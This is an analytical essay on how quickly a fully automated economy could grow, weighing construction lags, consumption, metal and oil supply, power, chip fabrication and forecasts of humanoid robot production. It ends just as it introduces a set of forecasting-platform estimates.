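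In 1980 a NASA summer study outlined an automatic factory for the Moon that could copy itself. A solar-powered "seed" of about 100 tonnes, sent from Earth, would dig up lunar soil, refine it, make parts and assemble another factory like itself. The intended copying time was about one year.

The agreement with the economic estimates is probably a coincidence, because one year was an assumption of the design and nobody has built such a factory. The study is more useful on what engineers call closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make, which input-output tables don't show. A small plant could produce beams, casings and simple motors from local material, but computer chips and precision parts would need a lot of specialised equipment, so it might be easier to bring those from Earth.

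If lunar factories needed even a few per cent of their mass from Earth, the industry would soon grow only as fast as the shipments. At 4%, the first copy would need four tonnes of imported parts. If the factories doubled every year, the 512 built in the tenth year would need about 2,000 tonnes, and shipments would have to keep doubling every year to sustain that growth.

A whole economy is closed in this sense because its industries together make everything they use, so the problem doesn't affect Binder's calculation. But a single company or country that tried to build a self-copying industry would need chips, bearings and gears from outside, and the same arithmetic would apply to it as to the factory on the Moon.

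### If people still do some of the work

Few economists who study the question dispute that full automation would speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek, for example, find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if people still did all the research. Economists disagree about what would happen if people still did some of the tasks, and about how long that would last.

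In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a detailed model of Jones's argument about weak links. In the model, machines or people can do each task. Machines improve faster than people, so moving tasks to machines speeds up growth, but output can never exceed what the slowest task allows.

This limit is stricter when the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is lower. At zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, so extra output of one is useless without more of all the others. At one, a large enough surplus of some tasks can always make up for a shortage of others. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They point out that companies have vastly more computing power than in 2000, yet the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. One would expect this if the tasks that computers can't do soon limit the value of more computing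 power.

Suppose machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks and people still had to do the other 5%. With nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

$$20^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)},$$

which is only 3.6 when $\sigma$ is 0.3. Binder's twentyfold growth, by contrast, relies on the freed workers moving to the remaining task. The two answers seem to conflict, but the same model can produce both. With equally important tasks and equally skilled workers, the largest possible gains are:

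| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay where they are | All workers move to the remaining task |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | no gain | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder's twentyfold estimate already allows for the strictest possible form of weak links, in which every task is needed in fixed proportion to the others. It also assumes that all workers can move into the jobs that remain. Lee's objections, that those jobs are scattered around the world and need unwritten skills, therefore challenge an assumption the estimate depends on. If no workers could move and the proportions were fixed, automating 95% of the work would not increase output.

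Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would run short of people again in its fifth year. Binder expects that machines could probably do the last tasks by then. This is possible, but his tables can't support a forecast about technology. If he is wrong, Jones and Tonetti's model implies that growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

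Their own projections show far slower growth than Binder's. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones, notes that growth in this fast case reaches 13% by 2040. It forecasts at least 30% by then, mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones considers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

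These projections need as much caution as Binder's. Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks had been automated in each period. If automation had proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement in the private business sector would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, leaving almost no evidence there that machines improve faster. They also hold investment at 20% of output, whereas Binder's highest growth rates require the economy to reinvest everything. In their model, machines take over tasks gradually, as they have in the past, so the model would not fit an AI that could suddenly do any remote job.

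The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti project the value of everything the economy produces, including care, teaching and entertainment. Binder counts physical output and argues that whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters does not affect how quickly factories can build factories. That seems right, because some of the tasks Jones and Tonetti suggest people might keep for decades, such as helping a confused patient through the night or running a kindergarten, would not delay a steelworks.

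But their list also includes rewiring a renovated building, which is close to ordinary industrial maintenance. Every old building is different, so the electrician has to find out what is behind the wall before starting. Repairing a robot after an unusual breakdown is similar. If such repairs were the twentieth task, the number of people willing to do them would limit the fleet.

That limit might be a long way off. On the staffing figures from earlier, ten million technicians could maintain 750 million robots if each broke down every 1,000 hours, but only about 37 million if each broke down every 50 hours. Starting from the roughly 70,000 humanoids that factories will have made in 2025 and 2026, the more reliable fleet could double about thirteen times before technicians ran out, and the less reliable one about nine times. Better reliability would therefore postpone the shortage, but robots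 that could do the repairs themselves would remove it.

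## Estimates of the delays from construction, energy, minerals and chips

Binder first estimates a doubling time of one year, leaving out construction delays, poorer ores and consumption, and then corrects for each. The corrections are moderate for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry, but much larger for one that starts with today's factories, mines and power stations.

### What waiting does to growth

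A construction lag is the delay between committing materials to a plant and the plant's first output. Suppose each unit of working capital makes $k$ units of new capital a year, and new capital takes $T$ years to enter service. The capital that starts work today then comes from the smaller economy of $T$ years ago. If the economy grows at a steady rate $g$, it was smaller by a factor of $e^{-gT}$, so

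$$g = k\,e^{-gT}.$$

The growth rate appears on both sides because waiting costs more when the economy grows faster. With $k = 0.8$ and a half-year delay, the solution is 0.59. The table also shows what happens if better machines double $k$:

| Delay | Growth if $k$ = 0.8 | Growth if $k$ = 1.6 | Gain from better machines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 | 100% |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 0.98 | 65% |
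| One year | 0.49 | 0.75 | 54% |
| Two years | 0.38 | 0.54 | 44% |

Better machines raise growth much less when building takes a long time. With a two-year delay, doubling the machines' productivity raises growth from 0.38 to 0.54. Cutting the delay to six months instead, without changing productivity, raises it to 0.59. Binder's faster estimates, in which the economy doubles every four to eight months, are therefore more sensitive to building times than his one-year estimate.

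The delay in this formula is about half the construction time. Builders pour the foundations early and install the last machines just before production starts, so the average dollar of capital is spent about halfway through. A factory that takes a year to build therefore counts as a half-year delay. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives one to two years as the usual construction time for a factory, and suggests that robot crews working day and night could cut it to three to six months.

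Binder's full model has separate delays for buildings and equipment. A half-year delay for buildings alone lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.68, while the same delay for equipment alone lowers it to 0.64. The effects are similar because buildings and equipment each make up roughly half of the capital. Building factory shells faster would therefore achieve little if specialised machines still took more than a year to arrive, as some do now. A two-year delay for buildings, with no delay for equipment, lowers growth to 0.49, which is higher than the simple formula suggests because only about half of the capital is delayed.

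### Why the first doubling takes longest

Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, while a self-copying one needs machinery, metal and construction. Primary metals are 0.6% of American output and would be 6.7% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Binder expects that if AI could suddenly do every job, investors would outbid each other for machinery and construction workers. Physical goods would cost more for a time, and more people might work in factories.

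A simple calculation shows why this start-up phase takes years. Suppose investors put a fraction $f$ of the existing economy's output $Y$ into a new sector that robots run, and this sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital $K$ then grows according to

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + fY.$$

If producing one dollar of output a year takes $\kappa$ dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy, and total output has doubled, after

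$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\kappa g}{f}\right).$$

With $g = 0.6$ and $\kappa = 3$, this takes 4.5 years if investors divert 13% of output, roughly the share Americans now invest in physical capital. If they divert only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less adds only eight years because the new sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. A small group of enthusiastic investors could therefore start the process.

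Binder also models the transition with 71 industries. Each industry can produce only as much as its installed capital allows, and a planner allocates new capital each year. People keep consuming at least as much as they do now. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity grows most slowly of the important sectors because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a lot of capital per dollar of electricity.

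Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats the output of utilities, which is mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size. With factories running day and night, the first doubling takes:

| Output saved | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything above today's consumption | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
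| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

With half of output saved and a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. By then the economy has enough machinery and metal production to grow at close to its maximum rate.

A half-year delay adds 1.7 years at this savings rate because the delays accumulate. New power stations have to wait for new machinery, which has to wait for new steelworks. Saving more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

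Reusing existing buildings and equipment doesn't help much either. Recovering even an unrealistically large share of their materials would save a few months at most. Most existing capital is still producing things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

The 4.3 years begin only once machines can do every job in the economy, so the estimate leaves out the years in which AI can program robots but people still repair them. It also looks optimistic because it can't show shortages of particular machines, a limit it shares with the more detailed tables, and because it assumes a planner who never builds the wrong plant. The American government paid for several aircraft factories it hardly used. However, companies might already have built many robots and machine tools by the time full automation arrived, which would shorten the transition and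 partly offset these errors.

### How much people consume

Once the transition is over, the growth rate depends on what people do with the output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the corrections one at a time:

| Included in the estimate | Machines run at emergency hours | Machines never stop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robots and computing | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) |
| Doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 0.70 (1.0 year) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
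| Construction lags | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| Consumption | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

The lags here average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The result, 0.59, matches the result of the simple formula above only by coincidence.

At emergency hours, consumption lowers growth by more than mining costs and construction lags combined. Binder estimates its effect with a standard economic formula for how much a society should save:

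$$g_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{g - \rho}{\theta}.$$

Here $\rho$ is how heavily people discount the future, including the risk that a disaster prevents them from enjoying it, and $\theta$ is how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. His figures fit a $\rho$ of about 0.1 and a $\theta$ of about 1.5. Published estimates of $\theta$ run from about 1 to 2. With $g = 0.59$ and the same $\rho$, that range gives doubling times of 1.4 to 2.8 years, so disagreement about $\theta$ affects the doubling time as much as most of the engineering constraints do.

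Binder thinks competition would raise saving. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will produce more than twice as much after two years. This is a good reason to expect military rivals to save a lot, but a weaker reason to expect it of households and voters, who might reasonably want to enjoy some of the new wealth. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

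In his August article, Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. That is correct if the economy would double every ten months when reinvesting all of its output, but the ten-month figure leaves out construction lags and more expensive mining. If growth under full reinvestment were instead 0.59 per year, reinvesting half would give a doubling time of a little over two years.

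People might also run out of things to want, which would leave less reason to build factories. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That demand would support more than three doublings of output, provided poor people could pay for the goods.

### Copper and other metals

Copper is the common metal most likely to hold back growth. Miners have used up much of the best ore, and the average grade has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. With poorer ore, miners have to process more rock for each tonne of copper, which takes more trucks, crushers and mills. Halving the grade roughly doubles the capital needed per tonne.

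At a grade of 0.49%, a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of ore. If the economy grew fivefold with today's materials, mines would have to work ore of about 0.25%, which takes 400 tonnes and roughly twice the equipment. Refining costs would not rise in the same way, because mills turn both ores into a concentrate of the same quality before smelting. The same method gives these increases in mining capital per tonne for other metals:

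| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times as large | Ten times as large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Dysprosium (for magnets) | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |

Even large increases in metal mining costs hardly change overall growth. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much capital, Binder's estimate of the growth rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.780. Mining is a small part of the economy, and the metal a fast-growing economy needs most is steel, which comes from abundant ore.

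The amount of copper in the ground is a more serious limit. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. The US Geological Survey, whose figures Binder uses, puts reserves at 980 million tonnes and identified resources at about 2.1 billion. Doubling the world's stock of copper would use most of the reserves. A fivefold increase would take another 3.2 billion tonnes, which is more than geologists have identified but less than the estimated total of five to six billion, including undiscovered deposits. A tenfold increase would take 7.2 billion, more than that total. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

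Mines also have to dig the copper up quickly enough. They now produce about 23 million tonnes a year, so another 800 million would take 35 years at the current rate. Producing it in four years would require almost nine times the current output. A robot economy would need somewhat less copper than this, because it would not have to copy the wiring in every house. Even so, mines would have to expand much faster than they do now, and a calculation based only on ore grades does not show how long that would take.

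Aluminium is the main substitute for copper. It conducts 61% as well as copper of the same thickness but weighs about a third as much. An aluminium cable therefore needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs roughly half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable for a conveyor but inconvenient inside a robot's wrist. Robot makers would probably keep using copper in small joints while power companies switched to aluminium.

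The switch would also increase demand for electricity, which is already the slowest sector to expand. Aluminium ore is plentiful, but smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, so replacing one tonne of copper with about 0.55 tonnes of aluminium would take around eight.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* includes the objection that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times today's GDP. Binder's own figures support this for copper and oil. But reaching 30 times today's output would take almost five doublings, and an economy that switched materials could grow further than one that copied today's products exactly. Metal shortages are therefore a weak argument against the first two or three doublings, though a better argument against a tenth doubling.

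### The end of cheap oil

Oil, unlike copper, is gone after use. The world has extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that roughly 0.5 trillion of the barrels already used went into making today's buildings, machines and roads. Doubling the economy with the same methods would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, including fuel for transport and heat during construction. An economy five times as large would need 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than remains.

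Oil would get expensive well before it ran out. The first doubling would use 175 to 250 billion barrels a year if it took four years, or five to seven times current production. Producers can break even at $27 a barrel in the Middle East, but need about $65 for oil sands and $90 in the Arctic. Raising output only 10% from today's 100 million barrels a day would require more oil from the expensive sources. A rapidly growing economy would therefore have to replace much of its oil almost from the beginning.

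Natural gas would last longer, since the world has used only about 16% of it. Binder estimates that gas would become a serious limit once the economy reached eight to ten times its current size. Coal would last longer still, but burning so much of it would do enormous damage to the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need about 1.4 times as much electricity to do the same work, even though electric motors waste less energy than engines. It would also need more capital for each unit of power. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses cost data from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory to estimate how fast the economy could grow if all its power came from one source (doubling times in brackets):

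| Power source | Growth at 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs | At projected 2035 costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solar, no storage | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.68 (1.0 year) | 0.74 (0.9 years) |
| Solar with 4 hours of batteries | 0.37 (1.9 years) | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.49 (1.4 years) |
| Wind | 0.57 (1.2 years) | 0.65 (1.1 years) | 0.67 (1.0 year) |
| Nuclear | 0.48 (1.4 years) | 0.50 (1.4 years) | 0.51 (1.4 years) |

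Today's mix of fuels gives 0.79, or 0.58 if oil and gas need five times as much capital. Factories that relied on solar power without storage, which does well in the table, would stop at night and lose most of the benefit of robots that can work around the clock. Binder acknowledges that four hours of batteries are not enough to last a night, so the second row is probably too optimistic for a factory that runs continuously.

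The table leaves out construction lags. If lags slowed growth by the same proportion as in Binder's main estimate, about 16%, the doubling time at 2030 costs would be 1.8 years for solar power with batteries and 1.6 years for nuclear power. Binder's August article therefore estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. If people also consumed half of the output, doubling would take more than three years.

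His headline rate of 0.59 allows for a doubling of mining and fossil fuel costs, which is a smaller penalty than replacing the whole power supply. It therefore doesn't describe an economy that runs mainly on solar power.

Different solar panels could remove much of this penalty. Energy payback time is the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as people used to make it. The energy supply cannot grow faster than

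$$g_{\max} = \frac{1}{\text{energy payback time}},$$

if all its output goes into making more of itself. For a solar power system built with today's methods, Binder calculates a payback time of 1.6 years, which limits growth to about 0.64 a year. But much of a panel's material is there to protect it outdoors for 25 years. Panels that only had to last one year could be much thinner. He estimates that a system of such panels, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could pay back its energy in about ten days and double within weeks.

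That estimate comes from a paper design, developed with the help of an AI model, that relies on a type of solar cell nobody yet makes at large scale. It covers the power system and the factories that build it, but not robots or chips. It is reasonable evidence that physics allows much faster energy growth, but weak evidence about the first few years, when builders would have to use the panels that factories can already make.

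### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

The transition model keeps current production methods, so its first doubling of electricity assumes building more power stations like today's, which are largely fossil-fuelled. Orders for gas turbines suggest this would be slow, since in 2025 manufacturers had reportedly sold their output for the next six years or more. In *The Rise of AI*, an assessment of power for data centres, the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, expects gas turbines and engines to meet most new demand over two to five years. It considers new nuclear plants, and transmission lines to distant solar and wind farms, feasible in five to ten years.

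These times are hard to reconcile with a first doubling in 4.3 years. If a new power station takes two years to build, the capital invested in it goes unused for about one year on average, and Binder's model then gives a first doubling in 5.8 years. By extrapolation, an average delay of two years would push this to about nine years. That is probably too pessimistic if the rest of the economy's capital arrives sooner. But electricity is the sector that limits the pace of growth, so delays there would matter more than delays in most other industries.

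Building a large power transformer takes about three months, but customers wait years because manufacturers have a backlog of orders. Binder leaves such backlogs out of his construction lags, since more transformer factories would shorten them. This makes sense for his long-run growth rate, because an economy that doubles every year would keep adding transformer factories, but less so for the first few years, when demand would rise before those factories existed. Transformer makers, like gear suppliers, also risk expanding for a boom that ends early.

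Grid connections also take time because engineers have to study whether the local network can carry the extra power, companies need permits and land, and crews may have to build new lines. AI could do most of the engineering studies quickly. In his faster scenario, Binder assumes that AI also eliminates all regulatory delay. That assumption is as much political as technical, since a better-written application will not necessarily persuade a landowner who objects to a power line.

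Factories could avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power, as some data centre developers are trying to do. They would still need turbines, or enough solar panels and batteries to keep working at night. A robot factory could also use a site that already has a large connection, such as a closed car plant or steelworks, but the number of such sites is limited. The earliest factories could therefore avoid the worst delays, while later ones would depend on how fast the power industry expanded.

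### Can chip production keep up?

Robots need computer chips to control them, and the most advanced chips come from some of the most complicated factories ever built. Binder replied to doubts that these factories' output could double every year by arguing that chips are a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy. Posting as djbinder, he added that the economy could compensate for longer waits by building more.

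If the economy grows at 0.59 a year and a chip plant takes three years to become productive, the lag formula implies that plants opening today must supply an economy 5.9 times as large ($e^{0.59 \times 3}$) as it was when builders committed the materials. The economy must therefore devote about six times as large a share of its output to chip plants as it would if they became productive immediately. Data centres are only 0.5% of output in Binder's economy, so a sixfold increase in their cost would bring them to about 3%.

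The extra spending works only if builders start three years ahead. If AI became able to do every job tomorrow, nobody would have ordered the extra chip plants three years ago. Until new ones opened, supply could grow only through plants already under construction and better use of existing ones. Binder's reply is convincing for an economy that has been growing quickly for several years, but much weaker for the first three years. He also said that he had not investigated chips in detail, and that his model could hide a shortage because it combines chips with other products in a larger industry.

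Recent projects suggest that three years is not too long to assume. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, announced a plant in Arizona in 2020 and needed at least four years to reach volume production. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy what actually bottlenecks the AI buildout in 2026* (2026) adds that a working plant needs another 12 to 18 months of process engineering before most of its chips are usable.

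AI might speed up this last stage less than one would expect. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points out that thousands of production steps interact in ways that engineers don't fully understand, so they have to make real chips to see where the defects appear. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to go through the factory, so engineers can complete only four to six full rounds in 12 to 18 months if each round depends on the results of the last. They can test single steps more quickly and run several experiments at once, and an AI could choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait nearly 90 days for the final result of each full round.

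A shortage of skilled workers is another limit, and AI is more likely to remove it. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, finds that this shortage would restrict the growth of AI chip manufacturing over the next decade, although a significant expansion is still plausible. An AI that could do the engineers' work would relax this limit, but it would first have to acquire the partly unwritten knowledge of TSMC's engineers. TSMC could record and share that knowledge, but it has little reason to help competitors.

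Memory chips provide a current test of whether more spending produces more chips. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, reports that memory now takes 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending. But the notes still list memory among the main shortages from 2026, following shortages of advanced chip packaging in 2023 and of power and data centres in 2024 and 2025. Manufacturers seem to overcome individual shortages within a few years, but each time another part of the supply chain becomes the limit. This pace is much slower than the yearly doubling Binder expects after the transition.

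### How many robots the chips could run

According to the notes, the next shortage, from 2028 to 2030, is expected to be in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. TBPN Digest puts the price at $350 million each and says an advanced plant needs dozens. ASML depends on a few specialised suppliers, such as the German lens maker Zeiss, so it cannot expand much faster than they do.

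TBPN Digest gives ASML's output as roughly 50 machines a year, while *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks* gives about 70, rising to about 100 by 2030. Both figures are second-hand. On the higher forecast, output would grow by only about 9% a year. The number of machines in use would grow faster, because each year's machines add to those already working. The notes include a forecast of about 700 in total by 2030, and subtracting the planned shipments leaves about 350 at the end of 2026. The number in use would then double in about four years, which is far slower than doubling every year but similar to the growth rate of electricity in Binder's transition.

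Whether this would hold back robots depends mainly on how much computing each one needs. According to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 3.5 lithography machines are enough to make one gigawatt of AI chips, so 70 new machines would be enough for about 20 gigawatts. Binder assumes that a server uses 12 kilowatts and, at Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, can run about 30 robots at once. One gigawatt would then run

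$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{12} \times 30 \approx 2.5 \text{ million robots.}$$

The lithography machines built in one year would therefore provide enough chips for about 50 million robots, without taking any from existing users. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, factories could build far fewer robots than that by 2030. Simpler chips, such as those that control motors, don't need EUV machines.

But at 100 times Carlsmith's central estimate, the same machines would support only about 500,000 robots, which is also the current limit from reducers. Robots would also have to compete for chips with every other use of AI, including designing products and running factories. If robots needed that much computing, chip supply would probably limit their numbers in the first few years, at least until engineers made the control models smaller or built robots that could do simple tasks with cheaper chips.

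## Forecasts and company targets for robot numbers

Even if gears, power and chips all allow rapid growth, few employers will buy robots until they can do useful work. Forecasts of robot numbers therefore depend on guesses about when that will happen and how fast factories can then increase production. They range from about a million humanoids a year in 2030 to a billion a year within twelve months of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

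### Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated in 2025 that once robots could do many physical jobs, converted car factories might make about a billion of them a year in under five years. He started from a cost of $100,000 per humanoid and an output of 10,000 a year, and assumed that the cost falls 20% with every doubling of production. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which multiplies the cost by

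$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

and brings it to about $10,700.

This estimate uses yearly output instead of cumulative production. If output grew tenfold a year, correcting for that would raise the final cost only to about $13,000. The learning rate is less certain. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast in which the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid falls from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 in 2030, while shipments reach 1.2 million a year. If makers had built about 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, total production would double about seven times by 2030, so the bank's figures imply that the cost of parts falls only about 10% per doubling.

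Todd's starting cost also fits Western pilot models, which cost $90,000 to $100,000, better than Chinese ones. The two differences roughly cancel out. If $35,000 of parts became 10% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, they would cost about $12,000 after ten doublings, so his final price is believable even if the assumptions behind it are not.

The estimate is weaker on maintenance. Todd allows a third of the purchase price per year, or about $3,300 for a $10,000 robot and $660 for the $2,000 robot he thinks possible later. But a technician's wage doesn't fall when robots get cheaper. If technicians cost $100,000 a year and each repair takes four hours, a robot running day and night would have to work about 600 hours between breakdowns to stay within the $3,300 budget, and about 3,000 hours for the $660 budget. Very cheap robots therefore have to be much more reliable, or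 other robots have to repair them.

### Why weight is a poor guide

The figure of a billion comes from comparing weights. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kilograms each they weigh 135 billion kilograms. If robots weigh 80 kilograms and converted factories handle half as much material as before, the car industry could make

$$\frac{0.5 \times 135 \text{ billion}}{80} \approx 840 \text{ million robots a year.}$$

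But much of a car's weight is sheet steel and large castings, while an 80-kilogram humanoid has dozens of precise joints. Floor space gives a much lower estimate. At Denain and Rivière's figure of 0.1 cars per square foot a year, the world's car plants cover about 900 million square feet. At their assumed 0.09 humanoids per square foot, all of that space would produce about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. A fivefold gain in productivity, like the one in wartime aircraft plants, would raise this to 400 million. Both figures assume that the plants stop making cars.

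Gears are a bigger problem, because making a billion humanoids a year would take 2,000 times today's supply of gear reducers. Even if suppliers could sustain the fastest growth that Denain and Rivière consider plausible, 10 to 30 times in about three years, they would need seven to ten years to reach that level.

Batteries look easier to supply. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kilowatts per robot, a four-hour battery holds 1.2 kilowatt-hours, so a billion robots would need 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries. Factories already make about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Denain and Rivière. Someone in the online discussion of Todd's estimate suggested that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium production, but that seems too high.

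A commenter on Todd's article expects the expansion to take 20 years. The commenter argues that car plants depend on many suppliers in the surrounding region and that one missing part can stop a factory, which is a good objection to counting only the final assembly plants. The commenter also compares humanoids to hand-built medical robots that cost about $3 million. That comparison is too pessimistic now that AGIBOT alone has built 20,000 humanoids.

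Todd also gives slower cases. Without converted car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. At 30% growth a year, which he considers a lower bound, it would take 44 years. The five-year figure is at the fast end of this range. It would require output to grow sevenfold every year from the roughly 54,000 humanoids that makers are on course to ship in 2026. None of the wartime industries that Denain and Rivière examined grew that fast.

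### A billion a year after one year

One reader replied to Todd that superintelligent AI could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of its arrival. The AI would study the records of today's car and robot makers and spend a week planning how to refit existing factories. After six months, those factories would be making about a million robots a year. The reader said SpaceX already seems to work about five times as fast as its competitor Blue Origin, and expected a superintelligence to outperform the best human managers by at least as much. Todd agreed that another fivefold speed-up was plausible, which would cut five years to one.

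Other readers were doubtful because robots have many more parts per kilogram than cars, so making them takes more machine time. Today's humanoids might also be too clumsy for the jobs that limit production, which would make current humanoid output the wrong starting point.

The first six months of this scenario are easier to believe than the second. A million robots a year is only twice the limit currently set by the supply of reducers. Going from a million to a billion in the next six months would require robot makers and all their suppliers to double output every 18 days. Better decisions can eliminate a lot of wasted time, which is probably how one rocket company outpaces another, but factories would still need grinding machines that nobody has built yet. Converting wartime engine plants took almost two years because they needed special machinery.

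### The case for decades

Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity from video, has made predictions with specific dates since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to stand near unless engineers find new mechanical designs.

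Neither prediction rules out large numbers of robots. Brooks thinks robots' dexterity may improve considerably but remain far below human level. He expects makers to give their robots wheels and simple grippers and still call them humanoids. A factory without people would also not need robots that are safe for people to stand beside.

Some of his objections to the companies' claims were already out of date in January. He wrote that their robots had done no practical work and could not recharge themselves, but Digit had moved 100,000 totes and UBTECH had shown a humanoid changing its own battery. His complaint that the robots are too slow is more convincing. Epoch AI finds that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, and argues that working 20 hours a day makes up for it, but it does so only partly. Such a robot would do between 25% and 83% as much work a day as a person on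 an eight-hour shift, so a million robots would replace fewer than a million workers.

In mid-2026, Brooks reviewed his older predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He keeps 2030 as the earliest date for dexterous hands to be generally available, and hopes for them by 2040. He had also predicted that neither robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks nor robots that carry parcels from a vehicle into a house would be in use before 2028. He now counts both predictions as correct 18 months early, because he has seen no convincing demonstrations. He thinks his 2030 date for an expensive robot that can get around almost any American home was probably too optimistic.

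This record is impressive, but a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year can fail only if it happens early. The record shows that many optimists were wrong, but not how long they will have to wait. Brooks also scores the predictions himself, and he admits that he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches. Launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, a rate he calls very high for a complex technology.

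Brooks argues more generally that hardware takes decades to spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he recalls first hearing a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway in 1987. By August 2026, Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake in all his examples.

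The growth rates of other popular products support his argument. If humanoid output doubled every two years, as output of solar panels and smartphones did at times of high demand, it would take about 28 years to reach a billion robots a year. But people designed, built and supported every technology in his examples, so his argument is much stronger for the years when people still do that work than for an industry that AI and robots run.

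Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain and expand its own physical infrastructure within 10 years, while Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. When he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches, the robots worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Six years later the company is much larger, but its robots are still far from everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs, the remaining human labour and low profits held them back.

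An older sceptical forecast was surprisingly hopeful about robots. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. They gave a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots would be invented and produced at scale, assuming AI could already learn faster than people and do their work for less than $25 an hour. Their doubts were mostly about other steps, especially reaching that cost, which they gave a 16% chance. If they had been certain about robots, the total would have risen only to about 0.7%.

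### What forecasting platforms expect

Denain and Rivière released their estimate together with a set of robotics questions on Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' predictions. None of the ten questions asks how many humanoids factories will make, but several ask when robots will be useful. The questions, which exmateriae posted, had these community estimates in mid-October 2026:

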